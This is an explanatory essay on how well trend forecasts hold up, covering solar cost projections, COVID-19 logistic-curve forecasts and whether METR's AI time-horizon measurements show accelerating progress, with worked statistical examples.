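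Carbon Brief's *‘Exceptional new normal’* (2021) reports that the IEA raised its forecast for growth in wind and solar in China by 45% that year, partly because more projects than expected were going ahead without subsidies. The update was a forecast, so the IEA couldn't defend it as only a scenario. The update put wind and solar additions in 2021 nearly 40% higher than the IEA had forecast a year earlier. That comparison is a little unfair because the earlier forecast assumed that the pandemic would do much more damage.

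Scenarios are hard to score because governments never keep the same policies for 20 years. A fair test would run the IEA's old models with the policies that governments actually adopted. If the models still projected too little solar power, the fault would lie in their assumptions about costs or how fast the industry could expand.

### How far off a trend forecast usually is

Farmer and Lafond wanted to know how far wrong a forecaster would usually be if she simply extended a technology's past trend. They studied costs instead of production, and began with 66 products and technologies, including transistors, plastics, milk and solar modules. They assumed that each one followed the rule

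log cost next year = log cost this year + drift + noise

where the drift is the average yearly change. If μ is the drift, costs change by a factor of about e^μ a year, so a drift of −0.10 means that they fall by nearly 10%. This model is a random walk with drift. A shock permanently shifts the path of costs, so the forecaster starts from the latest cost and not from a line fitted through all the past data.

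She estimates the drift from the last m yearly changes and assumes that it will continue. If K is the standard deviation of the noise, and the shocks in different years are independent, her average squared error after h years (on the log scale) is

K² × (h + h²/m)

The first term in the brackets comes from the new shocks, which accumulate each year. The second comes from her error in estimating the drift, which she repeats in every year of the forecast. For a forecast ten years ahead, the brackets come to 13 if she has 33 years of data and 30 if she has five. Her typical error is therefore about 1.5 times as large with the shorter record. The shorter record also gives her a poor estimate of K, so she may badly misjudge how uncertain she should be.

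Farmer and Lafond tested the model by making forecasts from earlier dates. At each date, they estimated the drift from the five latest yearly changes, forecast costs up to 20 years ahead and compared the forecasts with actual costs. This gave them 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted at every horizon. The gap closed when they allowed part of each shock to carry over into the following year. They chose the size of this carry-over to match the errors, so the good fit is partly by design, although a single value had to work for all 20 horizons.

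They found no clear bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, costs fell slightly more slowly than forecast, which suggests mild over-extrapolation, but there is little evidence at those horizons. Forecasts also improved as they used longer records, up to 16 years. If rates of improvement changed often, the older data would have made the forecasts worse.

Wright's law says that costs fall as cumulative production rises, whereas the method above uses only the passage of time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two and found that their errors usually had the same sign and a similar size, so switching to production figures would usually not correct a forecast that was far too optimistic.

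### The widening range for solar modules

In 2013, solar modules cost $0.82 per watt of capacity. Farmer and Lafond estimated a drift of −0.10 and noise of 0.15 from 33 yearly changes in cost. The table uses their full formula, including the carry-over of shocks.

| Year | Median forecast | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $0.74 | $0.55 to $1.00 |
| 2018 | $0.50 | $0.20 to $1.25 |
| 2023 | $0.30 | $0.07 to $1.26 |
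| 2030 | $0.15 | $0.02 to $1.13 |

The top of the range is 1.8 times the bottom after one year and 57 times the bottom after 17 years. Under the model, modules have about a 5% chance of costing more in 2030 than in 2013. A forecaster could therefore be fairly confident that modules would get cheaper, but would have little idea how much cheaper.

Even these ranges may be too narrow for a new technology. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of their 66 technologies, including crude oil and nuclear electricity, because the full record showed no statistically significant improvement. Nuclear electricity had become more expensive. A forecaster at the time would not have known which trends to leave out. This is a milder form of the selection problem with the hype cycle. Technologies that failed early are also less likely to have long cost records.

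### Extending a trend by its own length

One rule of thumb is that a trend nobody understands will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. In Farmer and Lafond's formula, this means setting h equal to m. The two sources of error are then equally large, and with independent shocks the typical error is K × √(2m). The expected change grows in proportion to m, but the error grows only with the square root of m, so extending a trend by its own length is safer when the trend is long.

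Given solar's drift and noise, someone who extends five years of data by another five would expect the log cost to fall by 0.50, with a typical error of 0.47. The chance that the cost rises instead is about one in seven, or somewhat higher once the carry-over of shocks is included. Extending 33 years of data by another 33 gives an expected fall of 3.3 and a typical error of 1.7, including the carry-over. The median forecast for 2046 is then that modules will be 27 times cheaper than in 2013, but the 95% range runs from 4% cheaper to about 700 times cheaper.

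Steeper trends aren't much easier to extrapolate. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the noise rose almost in proportion to the rate of improvement. The cost of sequencing DNA, for example, had a drift of −0.84 and a noise of 0.83.

None of this shows how long a trend will last. The model assumes a constant drift, though breaks in past trends did add to the errors that Farmer and Lafond measured. Their benchmark estimates how far costs are likely to end up from the extended trend line. Because it was built on costs, it probably understates the uncertainty for quantities such as solar capacity, whose growth rates tend to fall as they get larger.

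## Epidemic curves

An epidemic's growth rate also falls as cases accumulate, usually within months rather than decades. COVID-19 produced daily counts and many forecasts, so researchers can find both errors in the same data. People underestimated the spread as cases rose, and forecasters expected waves to keep growing after they had peaked.

### How people judged the spread

Between 17 and 21 March 2020, the official count of American COVID-19 cases rose from 7,038 to 24,583. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, asked Americans recruited online to guess the total on each of those five days. The average guesses rose in nearly a straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they understated the growth by 45.7%. Conservatives understated the growth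 more than liberals did, although they gave higher numbers for the first three days.

This test doesn't isolate errors about compounding, because participants had to recall recent news and weren't given a growth rate. Someone who vaguely remembered one headline figure might also have drawn a flat line. The experiment in *Intuition and exponential growth* did state the rate, and most people still guessed too low. Underestimating fast growth also leads people to underestimate the benefit of slowing it. When participants in the same experiment were asked how many cases would be avoided if the disease's daily growth fell from 26% to 9%, their median answer was 8,600, while the correct answer was about 986,000.

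Knowing about the bias doesn't seem to prevent it. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, 83% of participants who saw daily growth rates expected other people to guess too low, but they made the same mistake themselves.

Experts did better than the public but also substantially underestimated the pandemic. Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021), in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, surveyed 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the public in April 2020. The experts' predictions for the end of the year were more accurate even than those of the quarter of the public who scored best on a numeracy test.

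The experts worked in fields such as epidemiology and statistics, so their error is unlikely to have come from miscalculating compound growth. Like the IEA's modellers, they may have expected growth to slow sooner than it did.

### The logistic equation

An epidemic slows when it runs out of people to infect or when people reduce their contacts. The simplest description of this is the logistic equation:

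rate of increase = k × (1 − y/L) × y

Here y is the total number of cases so far, L is the ceiling and k is the early growth rate. Dividing the absolute gain, ky(1 − y/L), by y gives the percentage growth rate, k(1 − y/L), which falls from the start because every new case brings the total closer to the ceiling. The absolute gain, which in an epidemic is the number of new cases, is zero when y is 0 or L and peaks at the inflection point, y = L/2.

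If y₀ is the starting value, the solution is

y(t) = L / [1 + (L/y₀ − 1) × e^(−kt)]

Suppose the ceiling is 1,000, the epidemic starts with 10 cases and the total almost doubles each period at first, so k = ln 2. The formula becomes 1,000 / (1 + 99/2^t). The last two columns below compare this total with one that starts at 10 and keeps doubling.

| Period | Total cases | New cases | Growth | Constant doubling | Shortfall |
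|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | | | 10 | 0% |
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 98% | 20 | 1% |
| 2 | 39 | 19 | 96% | 40 | 3% |
| 3 | 75 | 36 | 93% | 80 | 7% |
| 4 | 139 | 64 | 86% | 160 | 13% |
| 5 | 244 | 105 | 76% | 320 | 24% |
| 6 | 393 | 148 | 61% | 640 | 39% |
| 7 | 564 | 171 | 44% | 1,280 | 56% |
| 8 | 721 | 157 | 28% | 2,560 | 72% |

New cases rise until the seventh period, but their percentage growth rate falls throughout. An observer who looks only at the number of new cases may call the rise acceleration.

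The shortfall is almost exactly y/L, the fraction of the ceiling that the epidemic has reached. (It would be exactly y/L if the exponential matched the curve's distant past instead of starting at 10.) If measurements are accurate only to within a factor of two, the gap can't be detected until about the midpoint, when the logistic curve is half as high as the exponential. Undercounting doesn't change the curve's shape if tests always find the same share of infections, such as one in five, but it does if that share changes.

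The slowdown can show up earlier in percentage growth, but noise can hide it there too. If each count has an independent error of about 10%, measured growth in the fourth period could easily be anywhere from 60% to 112%, so a fall from 98% to 86% could not be distinguished from noise.

### Why early data don't reveal the ceiling

Three exact values are enough to calculate the ceiling of a logistic curve, but even rounding them can make the result badly wrong. The first three values in the table, rounded to whole cases, are 10, 20 and 39, which give a ceiling of 400 instead of the true 1,000. If the third value were 38, the calculated ceiling would be 200, and if it were 40, the calculation would give no ceiling.

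Later values improve the estimate of the ceiling but don't make it reliable. A logistic curve through the totals for periods three to five (75, 139 and 244) has a ceiling of about 1,050. If the last total is 10% too low, the estimate falls to about 390. If it is 10% too high, the growth rate seems to be rising and no logistic curve fits. Using more data points averages out some of this noise, but early points contain little information about the ceiling.

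The problem is worse if the curve might not be logistic. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, give an example in which

growth rate = k × min(1, 2 − 2y/L)

In this model, the growth rate stays at k until the total reaches half the ceiling, then falls in a straight line to zero. An epidemic with a ceiling of 1,000 and one with a ceiling of a million would produce identical counts up to 500 cases, so no number of perfect measurements below 500 could be used to tell them apart. Statisticians call such a ceiling non-identifiable. A forecaster who fits a logistic curve to those counts will still get an estimate of the ceiling, but it will come from the choice of curve and not from the data.

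A real epidemic could behave a little like this if it starts in a small group that differs from everyone else. Sandberg and colleagues simulated two epidemics in which 10% of the population differed from the other 90% in immunity and incubation time. The two epidemics had the same case counts for 18 days and then diverged strongly. The same problem arises with new technologies when early adopters behave differently from later customers.

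### Peaks that are always about to arrive

When Sandberg and colleagues repeatedly fitted logistic curves to a simulated epidemic, the estimated inflection point tended to fall near the date of the forecast. It moved later as new data arrived, until the real inflection point on about day 20. Early estimates of the ceiling also tended towards twice the current total. These errors are equivalent because a logistic curve reaches its inflection point at half its ceiling.

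The three-point calculation suggests one reason for this. When noise bends the early curve downwards, the fit gives a low ceiling. When noise bends it upwards, the fit gives no ceiling, and the forecaster probably discards the fit. Published forecasts would then be too low on average.

Chen, Chen and Chen (2020), in *Reconstructing and forecasting the COVID-19 epidemic in the United States*, fitted a more flexible logistic curve to American cases from 21 March to 4 April 2020. The fit predicted a peak on 7 April, three days after the last data point, and a final total of 792,548 cases. The official count on 7 April was 395,011, almost exactly half the predicted total. The 95% confidence interval for the final total was only 789,162 to 795,934, but reported cases passed 800,000 on 21 April.

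The forecast was accurate for about a week. It predicted 31,582 new cases for 9 April, and officials reported 31,705. But the fitted curve implies only about 10,000 new cases on 21 April, when the country was still reporting 26,000 to 35,000 a day. The confidence interval was narrow because it allowed for noise in the data but not for the possibility that the epidemic would follow a different curve.

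Global forecasts failed in a similar way. Sandberg and colleagues cite one from July 2020, based partly on a logistic model, that predicted the pandemic would peak in late October with 14.12 million cumulative infections. By September 2021, the actual number was at least ten times as high. They also note that forecasters fitting similar curves have repeatedly predicted an imminent peak in world oil production, but production has kept rising.

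These are examples of failures, so they don't show how often logistic forecasts fail. *Predictive accuracy of a hierarchical logistic model of cumulative SARS-CoV-2 case growth* (Kriston, 2020) provides a fairer test. Kriston made forecasts for 251 countries and regions using data up to 29 March 2020, and later compared them with the reported totals. His model assumed that epidemics would follow similar courses everywhere, so it used data from other regions to help forecast those with little data. The table shows how often the forecasts were wrong by more than a factor of three.

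| Forecast horizon | Less than a third of the actual total | More than three times the actual total |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 12.4% | 7.2% |
| One month | 19.5% | 19.1% |
| Two months | 28.7% | 19.5% |

The median error was below 20% at every horizon. More forecasts were far too low than far too high, except at one month, when the two were about equally common.

Among regions that had reached 10,000 cases after two months, the errors look much more lopsided. Forecasts were too low by a factor of about 440 for Bangladesh and 48 for India, while the largest overestimate, for Austria, was by a factor of four. But this comparison leaves out regions with few cases, where forecasts were more likely to be too high. The low forecasts still matter more for planning, because they leave hospitals unprepared for the largest outbreaks.

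A logistic curve can also fit one wave well without predicting the next. Deif and El-Naggar (2021), in *Modeling the COVID-19 spread, a case study of Egypt*, report that their model closely matched the timing and size of Egypt's first wave. The second wave arrived before they had revised the paper.

### Slowing without stopping

A logistic curve has no way to represent an epidemic that slows down and then keeps growing at a lower rate. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, studied this possibility with a model of lockdown in Spain. In the model, uninfected people enter confinement at a daily rate q and leave it at a daily rate p. While most of the population remains uninfected, the growth rate of active cases is

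growth rate = β × (share of people outside confinement) − (recovery and death rate)

where β measures how easily the disease spreads. The share outside confinement gradually falls from 100% to p/(p + q). If the final growth rate is below zero, the epidemic peaks. Otherwise, exponential growth continues at a slower pace until enough people have been infected.

The curve bends downwards in both cases, so the bend doesn't show that the epidemic is under control. Using data up to 29 March 2020, Castro and colleagues estimated typical values of 0.425 for β, 0.021 for recoveries and deaths, 0.062 for q and 0.007 for p. These values imply the following changes over time.

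| | Share outside confinement | Doubling time of active cases |
|---|---|---|
| Before the lockdown | 100% | 1.7 days |
| 29 March | 36% | 5 days |
| Eventually | 10% | 31 days |

The epidemic would peak only if the share of people outside confinement fell below 5%. On 29 March, that share was still around 36%, and a forecaster had to judge whether it would settle at 10% or below 5%. Small differences in the estimated rates led to opposite answers. Castro and colleagues estimated only a 26% chance that the existing measures would produce a peak.

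Cases did peak around 18 April, but this doesn't prove the forecast wrong. Events with a 26% chance often happen, and Spain tightened its lockdown on 30 March. Even with data up to 9 May, three weeks after the peak, the model's estimates of when active cases would fall below 1,000 spanned about three months.

Castro and colleagues argue that better data would not solve the problem. They used a version of the model in which the epidemic never came under control to generate artificial, error-free case counts. Fitting the model to the growth phase still gave a wide range of possible futures, including a 3% chance of control. However, their statistical method still allowed for errors in the data, which presumably accounts for some of the remaining uncertainty. Their case is stronger for real epidemics, where the counts are noisy and governments change the rules in response to forecasts.

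### Forecasts that overshot the peak

Forecasters also over-extrapolated. In *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK*, people and a combination of computer models both predicted too few British cases at the start of the study period in 2021. They then overshot the peak of 17 July and predicted far too many cases for the next three weeks. Their ranges were also too narrow, and those that should have contained the true number 90% of the time did so only 62% to 69% of the time.

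In the worked series, new cases rose by 41% in the sixth period, from 105 to 148. Someone who expects that growth rate to continue will forecast 295 new cases for the eighth period, almost twice the actual 157. This error is over-extrapolation rather than exponential growth bias, because the forecaster compounded correctly.

Over-extrapolation can also produce forecasts that are too low. If a new variant or the end of restrictions raises growth from 5% a week to 40% at the start of a wave, a forecaster who extends the 5% will predict too few cases. Low forecasts early in a wave are therefore not proof of exponential growth bias.

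*Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response* reports a similar pattern for 2020 to 2022. The forecasts tended to be too low when waves began and too high at their peaks, although in the examples shown, the ranges for four weeks ahead still included the actual peaks. According to *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, most case forecasts for the two countries did little more than extend the trend. Two detailed simulations did anticipate a downturn in Poland. Their developers drew on experience with earlier Polish restrictions, so they had information, missing from the case curve, about what would slow the spread.

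### Several curves in one total

The percentage growth rate of a logistic curve, k(1 − y/L), falls as y rises. If the observed rate is rising, and noise or wider testing doesn't account for the rise, a single logistic curve can't fully explain the data. The sum of several logistic curves that start at different times can have a rising rate for a while.

Suppose a second outbreak starts with 10 cases in period six of the worked series. It also doubles at first, but its ceiling is 10,000. The table shows the combined total.

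| Period | First outbreak | Second outbreak | Total | Growth of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 838 | 79 | 917 | 21% |
| 10 | 912 | 158 | 1,069 | 17% |
| 11 | 954 | 310 | 1,264 | 18% |
| 12 | 976 | 602 | 1,578 | 25% |
| 13 | 988 | 1,136 | 2,124 | 35% |
| 14 | 994 | 2,040 | 3,034 | 43% |
| 15 | 997 | 3,388 | 4,385 | 45% |
| 16 | 998 | 5,062 | 6,060 | 38% |

The total's growth rate rises from 17% to 45%, although both outbreaks are slowing throughout. The growth rate of a total is the average of the growth rates of its parts, weighted by their size. As the faster outbreak becomes a larger share of the total, it pulls the average up. By period 16, this effect is no longer large enough to offset the slowdown in the second outbreak.

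For about five periods, the total therefore grows superexponentially, although neither outbreak speeds up its own growth or the other's.

The 2003 SARS outbreak in Toronto slowed in March, picked up in late April and slowed again in May. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* applied a series of S-shaped curves to the outbreak, but the method could detect each turning point only five to ten days after it had happened.

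Separate counts for each outbreak would show the cause sooner than a longer record of the total. Most of the American cases that Chen and colleagues used came from New York and New Jersey, where growth was levelling off. Cases were still rising in states such as Michigan, Florida and Louisiana, and with separate curves for those states, the researchers might have seen that the national total would keep climbing.

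## Whether METR's time horizons have sped up

The time horizons in METR's chart, the best-known chart of AI progress, seem to have doubled faster since 2024. AI may have begun to speed up its own development, progress may have changed pace once for some other reason, or the measurements may be misleading. Epidemics can be ambiguous in a similar way, because the total can grow faster for a while even though growth isn't speeding up in any single outbreak.

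### How METR estimates a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR uses self-contained tasks that a computer can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled professionals to attempt them and defines each task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If nobody has produced a usable time, METR estimates one. Each AI model then attempts each task several times.

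METR assumes that a model's chance of success depends on the length of the task, t, in this way:

chance of success = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β]

Here h is the 50% time horizon and β is how sharply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR uses logistic regression to find the h and β that best fit the model's successes and failures. METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, imply a β of about 0.6. With that β and a one-hour horizon, a model would succeed on 70% of 15-minute tasks and 30% of four-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon would be six minutes.

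The second step is to plot the logarithm of h against release date for the leading models and fit a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time. METR doesn't use release dates when it estimates h, so the method doesn't force the points onto a line.

### How the doubling times changed

In January 2026, METR expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the doubling times. The brackets below give 95% intervals where METR published them.

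| Models released since | Old tasks | New tasks | Yearly growth at the new rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

Doubling times are shorter for later start dates with either set of tasks, which suggests a speed-up. But the switch to the new tasks also shortened the two recent doubling times by about a fifth. (The new figure for 2019 hardly moved, partly because it still relies on old estimates for the earliest models.)

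The switch lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 55% and 11%. Lowering the early estimates and raising the later ones made the trend steeper. Measured growth between the older version of GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 increased from 54-fold to 91-fold, although the models themselves hadn't changed. METR considers the new tasks an improvement but thinks they differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

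METR later found a mistake that had also steepened the line a little. Until March 2026, its software made the success curves too shallow, which tended to overstate the horizons of strong models and understate those of weak ones. METR says the correction reduced recent horizons by up to 20%. The doubling times in the table predate the correction.

### Three explanations

The simplest explanation is that the doubling time of horizons has stayed constant since 2019, and that noise and the choice of tasks produced the apparent speed-up.

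Alternatively, the growth rate may have changed once, which would give two straight lines with different slopes on METR's logarithmic chart. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's January update, argues that growth has sped up temporarily. It puts recent growth at about 10-fold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, and expects a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. The argument is based on how quickly companies can increase reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a training program rewards success. They can increase it very quickly while it uses little of their computing power, but not once it uses a sizable share. For example, a company that raises the share from 1% to 50% gets a 50-fold increase, on top of any growth in its total computing power. Raising the share from 50% to 100% would then only double the amount of training.

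The third possibility is that AI gives researchers more and more help in building better AI, so the line keeps bending upwards.

The table below applies an example of each explanation, starting from METR's estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6. In the last column, the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before.

| Months later | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling times shrink by 10% |
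|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 hours | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 6 | 22 hours | 34 hours | 35 hours |
| 12 | 39 hours | 96 hours | 125 hours |
| 18 | 71 hours | 272 hours | 613 hours |
| 24 | 129 hours | 768 hours | 4,980 hours |

After two years, the forecasts range from about three weeks of full-time work to about two and a half years. But after one year, the last two columns differ by only 30%, which is far less than the error in METR's measurements. It would take well over a year to tell from the chart alone whether a faster rate was steady or still rising.

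### How much noise could explain

In remarks published by METR, its staff member Thomas Kwa wrote in January 2026 that the error in a time horizon has usually been about a factor of two in each direction, and is larger for the newest models. Even a twofold error makes short-term comparisons nearly useless.

Suppose that horizons really double every seven months, and METR measures two models released six months apart. Each measurement has a 95% chance of being within a factor of two of the truth, and the errors are independent. The true growth is 6/7 (0.86) of a doubling. An error of a factor of two is one doubling, and two independent errors of that size combine to √(1² + 1²), or 1.41 doublings. The measured change will therefore usually fall between −0.56 and 2.27 doublings. At the low end, the newer model's horizon would seem 32% shorter than the older one's. At the high end, horizons would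 seem to double every 2.6 months.

Kwa notes that the errors are correlated between models, which makes comparisons somewhat more precise. An unfairly hard task, for instance, lowers the estimates for both models. With a correlation of 0.5, the range in the example would run from a 9% decline to a doubling every 3.2 months, which is still too wide to tell a constant rate from a large speed-up.

METR's actual chart has the same problem. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates for several leading models. Comparing each of four models with the next seems to show steady acceleration.

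| Models | Horizons | Time between releases | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to o1 | 4 to 40 minutes | 21 months | 6.3 months |
| o1 to GPT-5 | 40 minutes to 3 hours | 8 months | 3.7 months |
| GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 to 12 hours | 6 months | 3.0 months |

But METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours. The doubling time since GPT-5 is about eight months if the true horizon is 5 hours, and about six weeks if it is 66 hours. Allowing for the error in GPT-5's own horizon would widen that range.

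### Errors that affect the newest models most

Averaging over many models reduces random errors, but it doesn't remove errors that shift the newest models' time horizons in the same direction. METR had measured how long humans took on only 5 of the 31 tasks it thought would take at least eight hours. Kwa credits his colleague Tom Cunningham with pointing out that if METR's estimates for the other tasks are systematically wrong, it could be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025.

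The long tasks may be shorter than METR assumes, because when estimates are noisy, the highest ones are more likely to be too high than too low. In its March analysis, METR tried to correct for this, and its estimate of Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to about 7 hours 40 minutes. At one doubling every four months, that drop equals about two and a half months of progress. The correction had little effect on models before Opus 4.5, so errors in task length may have made recent growth look faster than it was. METR calls the correction very uncertain.

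Opus 4.6's horizon also depends on a few tasks. It falls to about 7 hours when METR excludes the tasks whose descriptions and solutions are public, mainly because the model did very well on a handful of machine-learning problems. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on them. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because occasional failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower and extended it further into the long tasks.

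The long-run doubling time is much more reliable than these examples suggest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that doubling times always changed by less than 10%, although the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts the trend line on a log scale without changing its slope.

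METR may have given harder tasks to more skilled people, a bias this reanalysis couldn't test. If so, the times recorded for those tasks are too short for a typical professional, and horizons are growing faster than the chart shows. Errors in task lengths could therefore understate the speed-up as well as exaggerate it.

### Choosing the start date

Choosing a start date after looking at the chart tends to exaggerate any break. Suppose again that horizons double every seven months, a new model comes out every two months, and each measurement has an independent error of up to a factor of two. The table shows the range in which a fitted line's doubling time would fall 95% of the time.

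| Length of record | Models | Measured doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4 | From a decline to a doubling every 2.7 months |
| 1 year | 7 | 4.2 to 21 months |
| 2 years | 13 | 5.6 to 9.4 months |

The true rate never changes in this example, but an analyst who tried many start dates and reported the steepest line would often find a speed-up. It would usually be in a short, recent stretch, where noise affects the slope most.

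A start date for the faster trend is more convincing if it is based on something other than the chart. The best candidate is the arrival in late 2024 of reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer and could plausibly have caused a break in the trend around then. However, AI companies announce so much that an analyst can probably find a plausible cause near any date.

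The best test is to compare the trend lines with models that came out later. If GPT-5 had a horizon of 3 hours in August 2025, METR's three January doubling times predict horizons of about 6, 8 and 12 hours for the leading model of February 2026. METR estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6, matching the fastest line. But the estimate's interval of 5 to 66 hours includes all three predictions, so it is only weak evidence for the faster rate.

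### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

The research organisation Epoch AI ran a more systematic test of this kind in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). It used four measures of capability: the logarithm of METR's horizons, the Epoch Capabilities Index (which combines many benchmarks), an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML (a set of unusual machine-learning problems).

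Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure. The slowest was a single straight line, and the fastest was a hyperbola that becomes infinite on a finite date. The others were curves that bend gradually, a line with one possible break, and a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. More flexible curves nearly always fit past data better, so Epoch judged all eight by their forecasts. It fitted each curve to the early data, measured the forecast's errors on later data, then added one more observation and repeated. The main comparison used forecasts up to six months ahead.

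Three of the four measures showed strong evidence that progress had sped up compared with a straight line from 2023 onwards. Across those three, separate lines for reasoning models and other models did best, with reasoning models starting from a higher level and improving two to three times as fast. Epoch repeated the test with four ways of selecting the data, including one that stops frequent releases from looking like fast progress, and reached the same general conclusions.

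This is good evidence against one constant rate, but weaker evidence about what replaced it. Several other accelerating curves did almost as well as the pair of lines on individual measures. Epoch also chose its curves after reasoning models had appeared. A forecaster in early 2024 would not have known to give those models their own line, so the test favors the pair of lines slightly more than a real forecast would have.

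WeirdML showed no acceleration: a single straight line fitted its data best. Its models get only five attempts at each problem and can't use outside tools, so recent training may have helped them less. Its data also cover only about a year before reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect. The other three measures mostly concern programming and mathematics, where companies can easily use reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. They also cover many of the same AI models, so they aren't independent of each other. Progress in these fields probably sped up in 2024, but it is much less clear that AI progress in general did.

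### Different curves that fit equally well

Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, asked what the horizon data imply about the shape of the trend. He used a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, and allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. He then tried four shapes for the growth of ability over time, which correspond to horizons that follow exponential growth, two types of superexponential growth and an S-curve with a ceiling.

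All four fitted about equally well, but they gave very different forecasts for when the 50% horizon will reach one month and 125 years of human work.

| Shape of ability over time | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (exponential horizons) | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Quadratic (superexponential) | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Power law (superexponential in this fit) | January 2028 | June 2030 |
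| S-curve | Almost never | Almost never |

The ranges around these averages are wide. For a 125-year time horizon, the 95% range is June 2031 to October 2033 for the straight line and July 2028 to March 2032 for the quadratic. Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite on a finite date. The data contained almost no information about that date, since they barely changed his initial assumptions about it.

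Moss's main analysis begins with GPT-4 in 2023. Even his straight line implies faster growth than METR's, with a doubling time of 4.3 months instead of seven. His results leave open whether the faster rate is steady or still rising, but they don't support a return to the old rate.

METR staff replied that their data go back to 2019 and that some of Moss's curves wouldn't fit the earlier models well. They guessed that exponential or slightly superexponential growth would fit best over the whole period. Moss then added the older data, and the four shapes still fitted about equally well. However, the early models produced a kink that no smooth curve followed closely. One might expect such a kink if the growth rate had changed once, but Moss didn't test a line with a break.

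The S-curve is the hardest of the four to rule out. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it doesn't fit one because it has seen no sign of a slowdown, and because early data can't pin down the ceiling, as with epidemics. (Researchers at Wharton have fitted one anyway.)

Moss also claimed that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long. METR staff disputed this, and he conceded that he had misdescribed their method. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and obtained 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. This dispute is about how long the horizons are, and it hardly affects estimates of how fast they are growing.

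### Doublings that are easier than others

On METR's chart, the step from 3 minutes to 6 is as tall as the step from 3 hours to 6, but the two might not require the same improvement in AI. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that no measure of AI capability has steps of equal size, which would make it impossible to tell from any chart whether capability itself is accelerating.

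Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined the size of the steps on METR's chart using 228 tasks and 26 AI models. METR's method assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine the shape:

log-odds of success = ability − β × f(log of human time)

where f can bend but never falls. They found that f is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks that take people half an hour are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

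Their two statistical models predicted success on tasks left out of the fitting better than a variant of METR's method did, on all 12 scores they used. Most of the improvement came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For individual AI models, the improvement was usually too small to distinguish from chance.

The flat stretch may explain part of the 2024 speed-up, though Nguyen and Fithian don't claim this. The leading models crossed most of it between March 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes, and December 2024, when o1 had one of about 40 minutes. A small improvement could have carried them across it quickly.

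Another of their results counts against this inference. Their estimates of each AI model's ability, once rescaled, almost exactly matched METR's horizons (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). METR's straight-line assumption seems to have accidentally smoothed out most of the flat stretch. If so, the speed-up on METR's chart is also a speed-up in estimated ability, and the flat stretch explains little of it.

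The result matters more for future measurements. Nobody knows how f behaves for tasks that take several weeks. If it has another flat stretch there, horizons could rise sharply without an unusual improvement in AI, while a steep stretch could look like a slowdown in AI progress.

### Measurements since early 2026

METR's tasks have become too easy to measure the newest models well. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

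On 20 November, METR published an update with new tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Some of the new tasks are much longer and more open-ended, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Models did worse on tasks that required judgment. For example, METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. As with WeirdML, the pace of improvement may depend on whether a computer can check the answers.

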